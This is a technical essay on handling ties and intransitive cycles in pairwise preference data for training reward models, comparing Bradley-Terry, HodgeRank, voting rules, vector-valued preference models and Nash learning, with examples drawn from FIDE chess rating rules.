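If each tie counts as half a win, A has 4.5 points, B has 6.5 and C has 4. A ranks above C because it tied every comparison with B, which beat C easily. Dropping the ties unbalances the design, leaving A with only its losing record against C.

Which label is better depends on what the ties mean. If the judges found A and B equally good, A's five ties with B, a strong response, are better evidence for A than its 3–2 loss to C is against it. If the judges couldn't tell A and B apart because they didn't understand the subject, the ties are little evidence about A, and only the narrow loss to C is useful.

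With Elo, the effect also depends on when the ties occur. If the ties come first, while all three responses still have 1500 points, the final ratings are the same as if the developer had dropped them.

Counting ties as half wins also puts B 96 points ahead of A. A developer who makes labels from the scores alone would mark B as chosen over A, even though every judge who compared the two called it a tie. Their results against C give some reason to prefer B, but a developer who trusts the direct comparisons should leave that pair out of the training data. The developer can still use the ties to compute the scores.

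### Tied pairs in training

Pipelines that train directly on judgments often discard close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Meta's Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses, and Alibaba's Qwen2 team kept only the most and least preferred of several responses. Both teams used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely the model becomes to produce it during training.

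Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping such pairs in the training data. For translation, they made tied pairs from the two translations with the closest automatic quality scores and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse, as did adding close pairs in summarization. When they replaced Bradley-Terry with Rao-Kupper or Davidson and labeled the tied pairs as ties, performance did not drop and the model stayed closer to its starting point.

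Discarding ties has a drawback too. A model trained only on clear pairs tended to strongly prefer one of two nearly equal translations. In one setting, its reward gaps on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version trained on ties. Developers of video generators report the same problem. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a loss with a tie outcome to keep the scores of tied videos close together. *SoliReward* (2025) treats pairs of good videos as ties so that no video gets an extreme score that a generator could learn to exploit.

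A simpler way to include a tie is to train on it with a target probability of 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives both responses the same score. *RENEW* (2026) compared this with dropping ties when training models that predict how simple game environments change, and found small differences that did not consistently favor either method. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines the two approaches by counting each tie as half a vote for each response, then discarding any pair whose votes split evenly.

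Some interfaces avoid ties by making judges choose a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that a judge who would have called a tie picks at random, and prove that the reward model then learns reward gaps with the right sign but too small a size. If equal responses would tie half the time, a true gap of 1 logit shrinks to 0.77. The proof assumes unlimited data. With only one forced judgment per pair, the label on two equal responses is random, and several such labels among the same responses can form a cycle.

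## Cycles and what each system does with them

Suppose judges prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these judgments. Whether the contradiction matters depends on what caused the cycle.

### Where cycles come from

The simplest cause of cycles is random error. If judges compare three responses in pairs and pick each winner at random, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. If the responses have a true order and each judgment goes against it with probability e, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e). At an error rate of one in six, roughly that of InstructGPT's contractors, the chance is 14%.

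Cycles can also arise when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people rank the responses as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people compare A, B and C. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

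A single person can produce the same cycle by weighing several qualities. If accuracy, clarity and brevity replace the three people in the table, a judge who picks whichever response is better on two of the three will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) therefore treats cycles as a normal feature of ranking data that deserves analysis, and not only as noise.

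Repeated judgments can separate error from the other two causes. If five people judge each pair and each errs one time in six, the majority is wrong only 3.5% of the time, and the chance of a cycle among the majorities falls from 14% to 3.4%. A Condorcet cycle remains, and with 100 judgments per pair its majorities would be around 67–33, more than three standard errors from an even split. Three equally good responses would still form a cycle a quarter of the time, but their majorities would stay close to 50–50, so the developer should look at the margins as well as the cycle.

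Researchers can distinguish disagreement between people from a conflict between qualities only if the same people judge all three pairs, preferably more than once. If most individuals are consistent and only the majority preferences form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between people. If one person repeatedly produces the same cycle, that person is probably weighing several qualities. Most preference datasets have one judgment per pair, and different people often judge different pairs, so researchers cannot use these datasets to tell the two causes apart.

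### How often judges produce cycles

The best measurements concern AI judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took responses from three models to the same instruction and had an AI judge compare all three pairs. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that covers tasks such as finding information and coding. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the results. They repeated this for four sets of three models:

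| Models compared | Cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to the 25% that random picks would give. Its preferences depended on the order of the responses in at least one comparison for more than 96% of instructions, so most of its cycles are probably weak evidence about the responses. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer cycles, and they were most frequent when the three models were similar. Some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping the order never changed its preference, which suggests that order bias was not the only cause.

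Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders of each pair produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both. These judges are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

Cycles were much rarer between whole models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. A developer who rates single responses doesn't benefit from this averaging.

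Comparable rates for human judgments of AI responses are hard to find. Xu and colleagues did not measure any. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes intransitive preferences in individuals as a long-standing research question and cites a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, but it reports no rate for judgments of responses. The 14% above is only an estimate of what error alone would produce.

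Developers can count the cycles in their own data if judges compare every pair once. Jiang and colleagues give a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith, which needs only each response's number of wins, W. For n responses, the number of three-way cycles is

$$\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(W_i - \frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2.$$

Eight responses contain 56 groups of three. A consistent ranking gives no cycles, and random picks give 14 on average.

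### Why one score cannot express a cycle

A system that gives each response a single score cannot favor A over B, B over C and C over A, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. The uncertainty in Glicko and TrueSkill moves a predicted probability toward 50% but never past it, so they always favor the response with the higher mean.

Bradley-Terry gives the responses in an even cycle equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in every pair, even if A beats B every time. Under Elo and TrueSkill, the order of the responses depends on which judgment came last.

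In an uneven cycle, most predictions from the scores can be wrong. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives an example with three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network. The researchers fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including these three.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
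| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo favored the wrong player in two of the three matches. Real games tend to mix a ranking with some cycles, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), and Elo relies on the ranking being a large part of the mix.

### A label can flip without a cycle

Scores can also contradict the majority when the majorities form a consistent order. Suppose 100 people judge each pair among responses A, B and C. A beats B 51–49, A beats C 51–49, and B beats C 99–1. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response in a majority of their direct comparisons. But Bradley-Terry puts B first, because in a balanced design it ranks responses by total wins, and B has 49 + 99 = 148 wins while A has 102.

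Relative to A, the fitted scores are +120 Elo points for B and −136 for C. They imply the following probabilities:

| Pair | Judgments | Bradley-Terry's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 99% | 81% |

Every Bradley-Terry prediction is off by about 18 percentage points. Fitting the 99–1 result requires a large gap between the ratings of B and C, and A's rating can only fall inside that gap. Elo run to convergence and Glicko with a single rating period also rank B first, because both rank by total wins here. TrueSkill, which uses a normal curve, produces the same order.

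*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) states in its subtitle that real games are "transitive, not additive". Preferences are transitive if they contain no cycle. Bradley-Terry also requires them to be additive, because it assumes that the log-odds gaps between responses add up.

One argument for ranking A first is that no rival beats it. If the developer had never sampled C, A would be ahead of B. C might be B with a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would then prefer B to C, even though the difference is small, while the choice between A and either of them would be a matter of taste. Under Bradley-Terry, near-unanimous preference implies a large difference in quality, so beating C raises B's score.

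The case for B is that A is divisive, while almost everyone finds B acceptable. Suppose the same 100 people judged all three pairs, each with a consistent ranking. The results then imply that at least 50 of them rank A first, at least 48 rank A last, and at most one ranks B last. B also beats a randomly chosen rival 74% of the time, compared with 51% for A.

This is an old dispute about voting rules. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses in the same order as Borda scores, provided the preferences cover all pairs. A developer who uses Bradley-Terry has therefore in effect chosen Borda over majority rule. In the example, the Borda scores are the win totals of 148, 102 and 50.

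With these numbers, the gap between A's and B's scores matters more than their order. A 51–49 split is only a fifth of a standard error from even, so it barely favors A. But a developer who uses the scores as targets would train the reward model to predict that B beats A 67% of the time, even though B won only 49 of their 100 direct comparisons. Training on the direct result, or leaving the pair out, avoids that mistake.

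A can win by a much larger margin and still not rank first. If A beat both rivals 66–34, B would lead with 133 wins to 132. A 66–34 majority is more than three standard errors from even, so the flipped label would contradict strong evidence. The developer might still prefer B as the less divisive response, but should make that choice deliberately and not leave it to the rating formula.

In a balanced design, a Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons, so it always scores above average. Bradley-Terry may not rank it first, but will never rank it last. A developer who pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest might therefore leave out the Condorcet winner, but will not label it as rejected.

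### Splitting the results into scores and a cyclic remainder

HodgeRank measures how much of the data a set of scores can represent. Jiang and colleagues developed it from Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that splits flows into simpler parts. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) uses the name HodgeRank.

Let Y_ij be the margin by which i beat j, so that Y_ji = −Y_ij. HodgeRank finds the scores s that minimize

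$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\big(Y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\big)^2,$$

where w_ij is the number of judgments for the pair. In a balanced design, the solution is an average, with each response's margin against itself counted as zero:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j Y_{ij}.$$

Whatever the score differences leave over is the cyclic remainder. In the 51–49 example, the margins are 2 votes for A over B, 2 for A over C, and 98 for B over C. The scores are (2 + 2)/3 = 1.3 for A, (98 − 2)/3 = 32 for B, and (−2 − 98)/3 = −33.3 for C. Going around the triangle, the split is:

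| Pair | Margin | Part the scores express | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +2 | −30.7 | +32.7 |
| B over C | +98 | +65.3 | +32.7 |
| C over A | −2 | −34.7 | +32.7 |
| Sum | +98 | 0 | +98 |

Score differences always sum to zero around a loop, because the loop ends where it began. The margins around this one sum to 98, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl of the triangle. The remainder spreads that sum evenly over the three pairs and accounts for a third of the total squared margin, although the majorities contain no cycle. In the Condorcet paradox with three people, every score is zero and the remainder accounts for all of the squared margin.

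B still has the highest score, so HodgeRank doesn't settle the dispute over A and B. It does show the developer that a single ranking fits these results badly. Jiang and colleagues call this a "certificate of reliability" and argue that a ranking without one describes the data incompletely.

They also split the remainder by the length of the loops. Some inconsistency appears in triangles. If judges skipped some pairs, it can also appear in longer loops that contain no fully judged triangle, such as six responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Inconsistency in triangles often concerns items of similar rank. In their example, people may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone may prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable for items far apart but not for neighbors.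 GPT-4-Turbo's cycles fit this pattern, since they were most common among similar models. Labels that compare a response near the top with one near the bottom are less likely to be part of a cycle than labels that compare neighbors.

With little data, the remainder is hard to interpret. If judges compare three responses once per pair and the results agree with a perfect ranking, the remainder still accounts for a ninth of the squared margin, because every margin is 1 and the gap between first and third should be larger. Using log-odds instead of margins avoids part of this problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proves that the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle when results follow Bradley-Terry exactly. But with one judgment per pair, every result is unanimous, and the log-odds of a unanimous result are infinite.

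HodgeRank takes little computation because it only needs a least-squares fit. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* reports a ranking of 17,770 films, computed with a variant of HodgeRank from about 100 million Netflix ratings.

### Rankings that overrule the weakest majorities

Some voting rules keep as many of the direct results as possible instead of averaging them, and overrule a majority only to break a cycle.

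Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, works through the results from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Suppose B beats C 90–10, A beats B 60–40, and C beats A 55–45. The method accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A. The final order is A, B, C. Bradley-Terry ranks B first, with 130 wins to A's 105 and C's 65, so the two methods give opposite labels for A and B.

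OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open dataset of conversations, used a version of this method. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that several volunteers independently ranked the replies to each message, and the project then merged their rankings. Because the majority preferences across several rankings can form a cycle, the project needed a rule for breaking cycles. Suppose two people rank the replies A, B, C and one person ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C, and two prefer A to B, so the method adds "A over C" before "A over B". It adds preferences in order of majority size and skips any that would create a cycle. The merged ranking is used to train preference models and gives the order of the replies, but no scores.

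Ranked pairs puts the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, so it ranks A above B in the 51–49 example. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes this property and also that near copies of an item don't distort the result. They can distort a ranking by win totals. Suppose A beats B and C 60–40 each, and B beats C 75–25. A leads B by 120 wins to 115. If the language model also generates a near copy of C, with the same results against A and B, B overtakes A by 190 wins to 180. Responses sampled from one model can easily include near copies.

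The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. In the cycle above, the order A, B, C contradicts 105 of the 300 judgments: 40 for B over A, 10 for C over B and 55 for C over A. Bradley-Terry's order, B, A, C, contradicts 125. In the 51–49 example, A, B, C contradicts 99 judgments and B, A, C contradicts 101, so the Kemeny ranking also puts A first, but only by two judgments.

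With three responses, ranked pairs and Kemeny both drop the weakest link of a cycle, but with more responses they can differ. *p-orderings* (2025) places both in one family with a parameter p, where a larger p gives big majorities more weight relative to small ones. Ranked pairs is at the large-p end of the family.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of items grows. Jiang and colleagues count avoiding this difficulty as an advantage of HodgeRank. The difficulty hardly matters for a single prompt with eight responses, because a computer can check all 40,320 orders almost instantly.

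The amount of data is a more serious limit. With one judgment per pair, every majority is equally strong, so ranked pairs has no basis for choosing which link of a cycle to drop, and several orders can tie under Kemeny. Both rules are most useful when several people judge or rank the same responses, as in OpenAssistant. Neither rule measures how far apart the responses are, so a developer who wants margins or probabilities as training targets has to get them elsewhere.

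### Ratings and reward models with more than one number

A model can keep a cycle if it gives each item more than one number. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which adds a vector c to the usual rating r. In its simplest form, the vector has two coordinates, x and y, and the prediction is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\big).$$

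The new term changes sign when i and j swap places, so the two probabilities still sum to 1. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j. The term therefore gives an item an advantage over any other that is less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Three equally rated items spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors.

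For the three Go programs, mElo predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. The actual rates were 70%, 100% and 60%, so it picked every favorite correctly. The close fit is not surprising, because mElo used 24 numbers, three for each of the eight programs, to describe 28 possible pairings. If a response received seven judgments, the extra numbers for each response would mostly fit noise.

A neural network can share what it learns across prompts, which makes extra numbers more practical. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a general preference model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a vector instead of a score. A fixed formula, similar to the term mElo adds, then turns two vectors into a preference. The ordinary reward model is a special case in which the vector has two coordinates, one holding the score and the other constant.

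The usual alternative is a pair model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is better. It can represent any cycle, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and the probability can change with the order of the responses.

| Model | Output | Runs needed for eight responses | Can express a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One score per response | 8 | No |
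| General preference model | One vector per response | 8 | Yes |
| Pair model | One probability per pair | 28, or 56 to cover both orders | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested the vectors on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several qualities. The general preference model correctly predicted every comparison in four such datasets, while Bradley-Terry reward models reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can match at most two of the three judgments in a cycle, or 67%, so three of the four Bradley-Terry results were near the maximum, although the paper likens the results to random guessing. The test shows that vectors can learn cycles built into the data, but it does not show that human preferences contain many cycles.

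On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the vectors raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. After three rounds of training, language models trained with the vectors won more AlpacaEval comparisons than those trained with Bradley-Terry rewards, but they also wrote longer responses, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in one setting. When AlpacaEval corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry versions were ahead in all four settings.

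A 2026 successor addresses a different weakness. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. With two coordinates, the three must surround the center of the circle, while the fourth would need all three within the same half turn, which is impossible. More coordinates help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for such a winner. Their hybrid model outputs both a score and a vector:

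$$\text{preference for } i \text{ over } j = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{v}_i^\top \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{v}_j}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

The matrix W makes the second term change sign when the responses swap places. The vectors have a fixed length, which limits the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score always wins.

On the harder RewardBench 2, the hybrid model scored 57.6% with the small base model, compared with 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger base model, it scored 71.0%, and the other two both scored 70.1%. The gains are about one point, and the general preference model's clear lead on the first RewardBench did not reappear. Huang and colleagues also found that the average vector was not zero, although their theory assumes it is, so the cyclic part may contain some ordinary ranking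 information. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that cycles in the data were the problem.

Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each response. Zhang and colleagues get it by averaging a response's preference over other responses that the language model generated for the same prompt. If the model produces A, B and C equally often, the average is zero for all three in an even cycle and puts B first in the 51–49 example. But the averages change as training changes how often the model produces each response. As C becomes rarer, B's easy wins over C count for less, and the ranking of A and B depends more on the narrow contest between them.

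### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues take that idea further and drop the score as the target. They train a pair model on human judgments, then look for a policy, meaning a way of choosing responses at random with certain probabilities, that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two players both use π*, neither can gain by switching. For an even cycle, π* gives each response a third of the time. When a Condorcet winner exists, π* always gives that response, so Nash learning picks A in the 51–49 example. Kim and colleagues identify this equilibrium with a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In practice, a penalty also keeps the policy close to the original language model, which makes its choices less extreme.

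Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward does. In their example with three responses, each of three groups has a preference between a different pair and is indifferent about the other two pairs, and the combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a Bradley-Terry reward is slightly higher for one response, and a policy trained on it without the penalty would produce only that response. The Nash policy produces the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A small change in group sizes changes these shares only slightly, but it can change which response has the highest reward.

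The equilibrium can look strange in an uneven cycle. In the earlier example, where B beats C 90–10, A beats B 60–40 and C beats A 55–45, the Nash policy returns A 73% of the time, C 18% and B 9%. C has the fewest wins but appears twice as often as B, because it beats A and A is the most common response. A user who receives C might reasonably ask why they didn't get B, which wins 90% of comparisons between the two.

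Nash learning is also sensitive to tiny majorities. Kim and colleagues point out that with two responses, both Nash learning and reward-based training always choose the one with slightly more support, so a shift of a few votes reverses the choice. They prefer a policy that reflects the share of people who rank each response first. Pairwise data cannot always determine those shares, because different populations can produce the same pairwise results. Their method therefore uses the range of shares that the data allow.

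This approach takes more resources than a reward model because each training step needs a response from the current policy, one from an opponent, and a model that reads both. Munos and colleagues build the opponent by mixing the current policy with the original one, which avoids storing old versions. The approach also provides no fixed score for sorting responses or making preference labels. Later work, such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), has looked for faster ways to reach the equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators.

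A pair model has an advantage over a Bradley-Terry reward model even when preferences contain no cycles. If preferences aren't additive, the Bradley-Terry scores depend on which responses appeared in the training data, just as B's lead over A depended on C. A pair model estimates each comparison separately, so with enough data, adding C would not change its estimate for A and B.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the Nash policy stays close to the one that ordinary reward-based training would produce. In the version they study, the first step closely matches training on each response's average preference against the original model's outputs, and cycles affect training only from the second step. They also consider Nash learning more pessimistic than reward-based training, since it optimizes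 against the worst possible opponent, and doubt that this is always the right goal. Without measured cycle rates for human judgments, a developer cannot assume that Nash learning is worth the extra work. The developer could find out with less work by collecting repeated judgments on a sample of prompts and measuring the cyclic part.

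## Who is compared with whom: lessons from chess and video games

Rating systems correct for the strength of each item's opponents, but the correction depends on the accuracy of the curve that converts rating differences into win probabilities. When every pair of responses is compared equally often, the curve hardly affects the ranking, because Bradley-Terry then ranks responses by their wins. But an error in the curve can change the ranking if some responses meet mostly weak opponents and others mostly strong ones. Chess players and gamers can often choose their opponents, and over the years they have found many of the situations in which rating formulas are inaccurate.

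### The 400-point rule

FIDE, the international chess federation, has long capped the rating gap in its Elo formula at 400 points, which limits the stronger player's expected score to 92%. Top players have a K-factor of 10, so each win over an opponent rated at least 400 points lower earns them 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, gained nine rating points by winning all 11 of his games at small American tournaments. His strongest opponent was rated 2250, according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025). Nakamura was trying to complete the 40 classical games he needed to qualify by rating for the 2026 Candidates Tournament, whose winner challenges the world champion. FIDE's *Changes to qualification paths for the Candidates Tournament* reserved one place for the player with the highest average rating over six months.

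FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, called such results "farming". *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that Nakamura's games triggered a rule change, but that Sutovsky said at least five other players above 2650 had regularly done the same. From 1 October 2025, FIDE applied the full rating gap to players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 grandmasters. When the gap exceeds 735 points, their expected score is 100%, so they gain nothing for a win and lose five points for a draw and ten for a loss.

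It was the fourth version of the rule in four years:

| Period | How FIDE counted gaps above 400 points |
|---|---|
| Until December 2021 | As 400 |
| January 2022 to February 2024 | As 400, but in only one game per tournament |
| March 2024 to September 2025 | As 400 in every game |
| From October 2025 | As 400 for players below 2650, in full for the rest |

About 24,000 players lost rating points because of the limit of one game per tournament, according to *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system* (Smerdon, 2023).

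In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who advises FIDE, explains the latest change. Sonas had earlier collected 199 games in which players rated between 2600 and 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The favorites scored 192 points, or 96.5%, which is about 12.5 points from every 13 games. With the 400-point cap, the expected score from 13 such games is 12, so a typical favorite gains five rating points. Without the cap, the expected score is 13, so the same favorite loses five rating points.

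Both versions therefore predict badly, in opposite directions. The cap also lets a player gain points indefinitely. Normally, as a player keeps winning, their rating and expected score rise, and the gains shrink to nothing. With the cap, the expected score stays at 92% once the gap passes 400 points, so someone who really scores 96.5% gains about 0.45 points per game on average, no matter how inflated their rating already is.

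Sonas thought a cap at 500 or 600 points would have matched reality better, since it would set the expected score at 96% or 98%. He also disliked the jump at 2650, where two players of nearly equal rating can gain or lose five points for the same results. He had no great objection to the change overall.

Other critics were harsher. Grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja pointed out that Elo's formula underestimates weaker players when the rating gap is very large, so top players should now expect to lose points against them. TarjeiJS also reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that FIDE ran no simulations before the change, and that Sutovsky considered them unnecessary. Grandmaster David Howell argued that farming had never been a big problem and that the new rule would drive strong players away from open tournaments. He would have left the formula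 alone and required Candidates contenders to face opponents with a minimum average rating.

Howell's proposal makes more sense. FIDE tried to discourage certain pairings by making the formula predict results that don't happen. A rule about who may qualify would have had the same effect without distorting anyone's rating. FIDE has since gone further than Howell suggested. The qualification rules it approved for the 2028 Candidates fill all eight places from tournaments and season-long series, and none from rating.

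FIDE has had a separate rule for rapid and blitz chess since December 2024. Under this rule, FIDE does not rate a game if the players' ratings are 600 or more points apart and one player is above 2600. Its software did not apply the rule for most of a year, and several players lost points when FIDE corrected the error.

### A strong response judged against weak ones

The equivalent in preference data is a good response that judges have mostly compared with bad ones. This can easily happen when a developer pairs each response from a new model with one from an old model, or adds deliberately poor responses to make the judgments easier.

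If the Bradley-Terry curve were exactly right, such pairings would do no lasting harm. But judges misread, get bored and click the wrong button, so even a far better response loses now and then. Suppose judges pick at random in one comparison out of ten, whatever the responses are like, and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry. A is truly 100 Elo points better than B. B is 400 points better than C, and C is 400 points better than D. Judges compare A only with D, while B meets C, and C meets D. With unlimited judgments, Bradley-Terry fits these gaps:

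| Comparison | True gap | Share of judgments won | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against D | 900 | 94.5% | 494 |
| B against C | 400 | 86.8% | 327 |
| C against D | 400 | 86.8% | 327 |

A ends up 494 points above D, and B ends up 655 points above D. The developer would mark B as chosen over A, although A would win most of their direct comparisons. Random picks shrink a wide gap far more than a narrow one, so the response compared only with much weaker ones loses the most points. Players above 2650 who follow Nakamura's example are in A's position, because no cap protects them and their occasional draws lower their ratings.

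A developer can correct for this by building the error rate into the model. With one random pick in ten, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

which never predicts more than 95%. Sonas's 500-point cap is a cruder version of the same idea. The error rate has to come from data, for instance from pairs with an obvious answer that the developer mixes in among the others. If the assumed rate is too high, the model overrates responses that beat weak opponents, much as FIDE's cap did. Comparing A with B directly is safer, since it removes the long chain of inferences.

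Lopsided pairings are also slow to correct a wrong Elo rating. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) shows that an underrated player gains fastest against an opponent rated halfway between the player's current and true ratings. If a response is rated 1500 but deserves 1700, and K is 32, each judgment against an opponent rated 1600 raises its rating by 9.0 points on average. Against an opponent rated 1000, the average gain is 1.1 points, so the same correction takes about eight times as many judgments.

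A chess player can exploit the rating system by seeking out informative opponents when underrated and uninformative ones when overrated. Bodwin and Zhang studied whether a different formula could make the choice of opponent irrelevant. They considered systems that keep one number per player, look only at the latest game and pass points from loser to winner. They proved that no such system can both make the choice irrelevant and represent an endless ladder of players, each of whom reliably beats the one below. If each player beats the one below 75% of the time, the ladder can have at most three players.

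They did find a weaker version that works. If the win probability rises linearly with the rating gap, as Sonas proposed for top-level chess in 2002, the choice among reasonably close opponents stops mattering. Sonas later found that Elo's curve fits better once weaker players are included. Because the quality of responses to a single prompt can vary enormously, it makes more sense to control which responses are compared than to look for a formula that makes this unnecessary.

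### Rating deflation and pools that barely meet

When two players have the same K-factor, the winner gains exactly as many Elo points as the loser loses. A child who enters at 1200 and improves to 2000 therefore takes 800 points from other players, who lose them without having become weaker. If many players improve this way, a given rating represents more skill over time, which chess players call deflation.

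FIDE tried to repair the damage on 1 March 2024. It gave every player with a standard rating below 2000 a one-time increase of

$$0.40 \times (2000 - \text{rating}).$$

FIDE's adjustment gave 400 points to a player rated 1000, 200 to one rated 1500, and 20 to one rated 1950. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change* that about 350,000 people, or 85% of all rated players, got an increase. Most of the changes came from Sonas, who described them in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024).

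The formula keeps these players in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them by 40%. Two players who were 200 points apart are now 120 apart, so the stronger one's expected score drops from 76% to 67%. Applying the same formula to response scores would not change any label chosen by rank, but a developer who keeps only pairs at least 100 points apart would now discard every pair whose original gap was below 167.

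FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400 and changed how newcomers get their first rating. According to ChessBase India, the new calculation adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to each newcomer's results. The draws work like Newman's prior, except that FIDE had to choose how strong the imaginary opponents are.

Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter on FIDE's Technical Commission, objected that the correction did not address the cause, because talented young players would keep taking points from established ones. vladchess's 2025 blog post *FIDE Ratings Revisited* argues that ratings above 2000 have kept falling without a decline in skill, and notes that many players are clustered at the new floor of 1400.

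Milvang's other objection matters more for preference data. Most chess players meet opponents from their own country, so the rating scales of national pools can drift apart. The average FIDE rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India. Milvang said nobody could tell whether that difference was real or artificial, and that compressing both pools would not help. Only games between Germans and Indians can show whether it is real. As Switzerland prepared to switch over, FIDE (2025) found that the averages of Swiss national ratings and its own differed by only nine points, but equal averages show a common scale only if the two groups of players are equally strong.

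Responses to different prompts are an extreme case, because judges never compare them. The same problem can arise between annotation rounds for a single prompt. Suppose a developer rates four responses, then generates four more with a better model and has judges compare the new ones only with each other. Each group's ratings average 1500. If the new responses are really 200 points better on average, a new response that should be rated 1650 is rated 1450. If the best old response is rated 1600, the developer would label it as chosen over that new response, although the new one would win 57% of comparisons between them.

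Judging old responses against new ones puts both rounds on the same scale, but it takes more than a handful of judgments. With n judgments between evenly matched responses, the standard error of the shift between the two scales is about 347/√n points, even if the ratings within each round are perfect. That is about 87 points with 16 judgments and 35 with 100.

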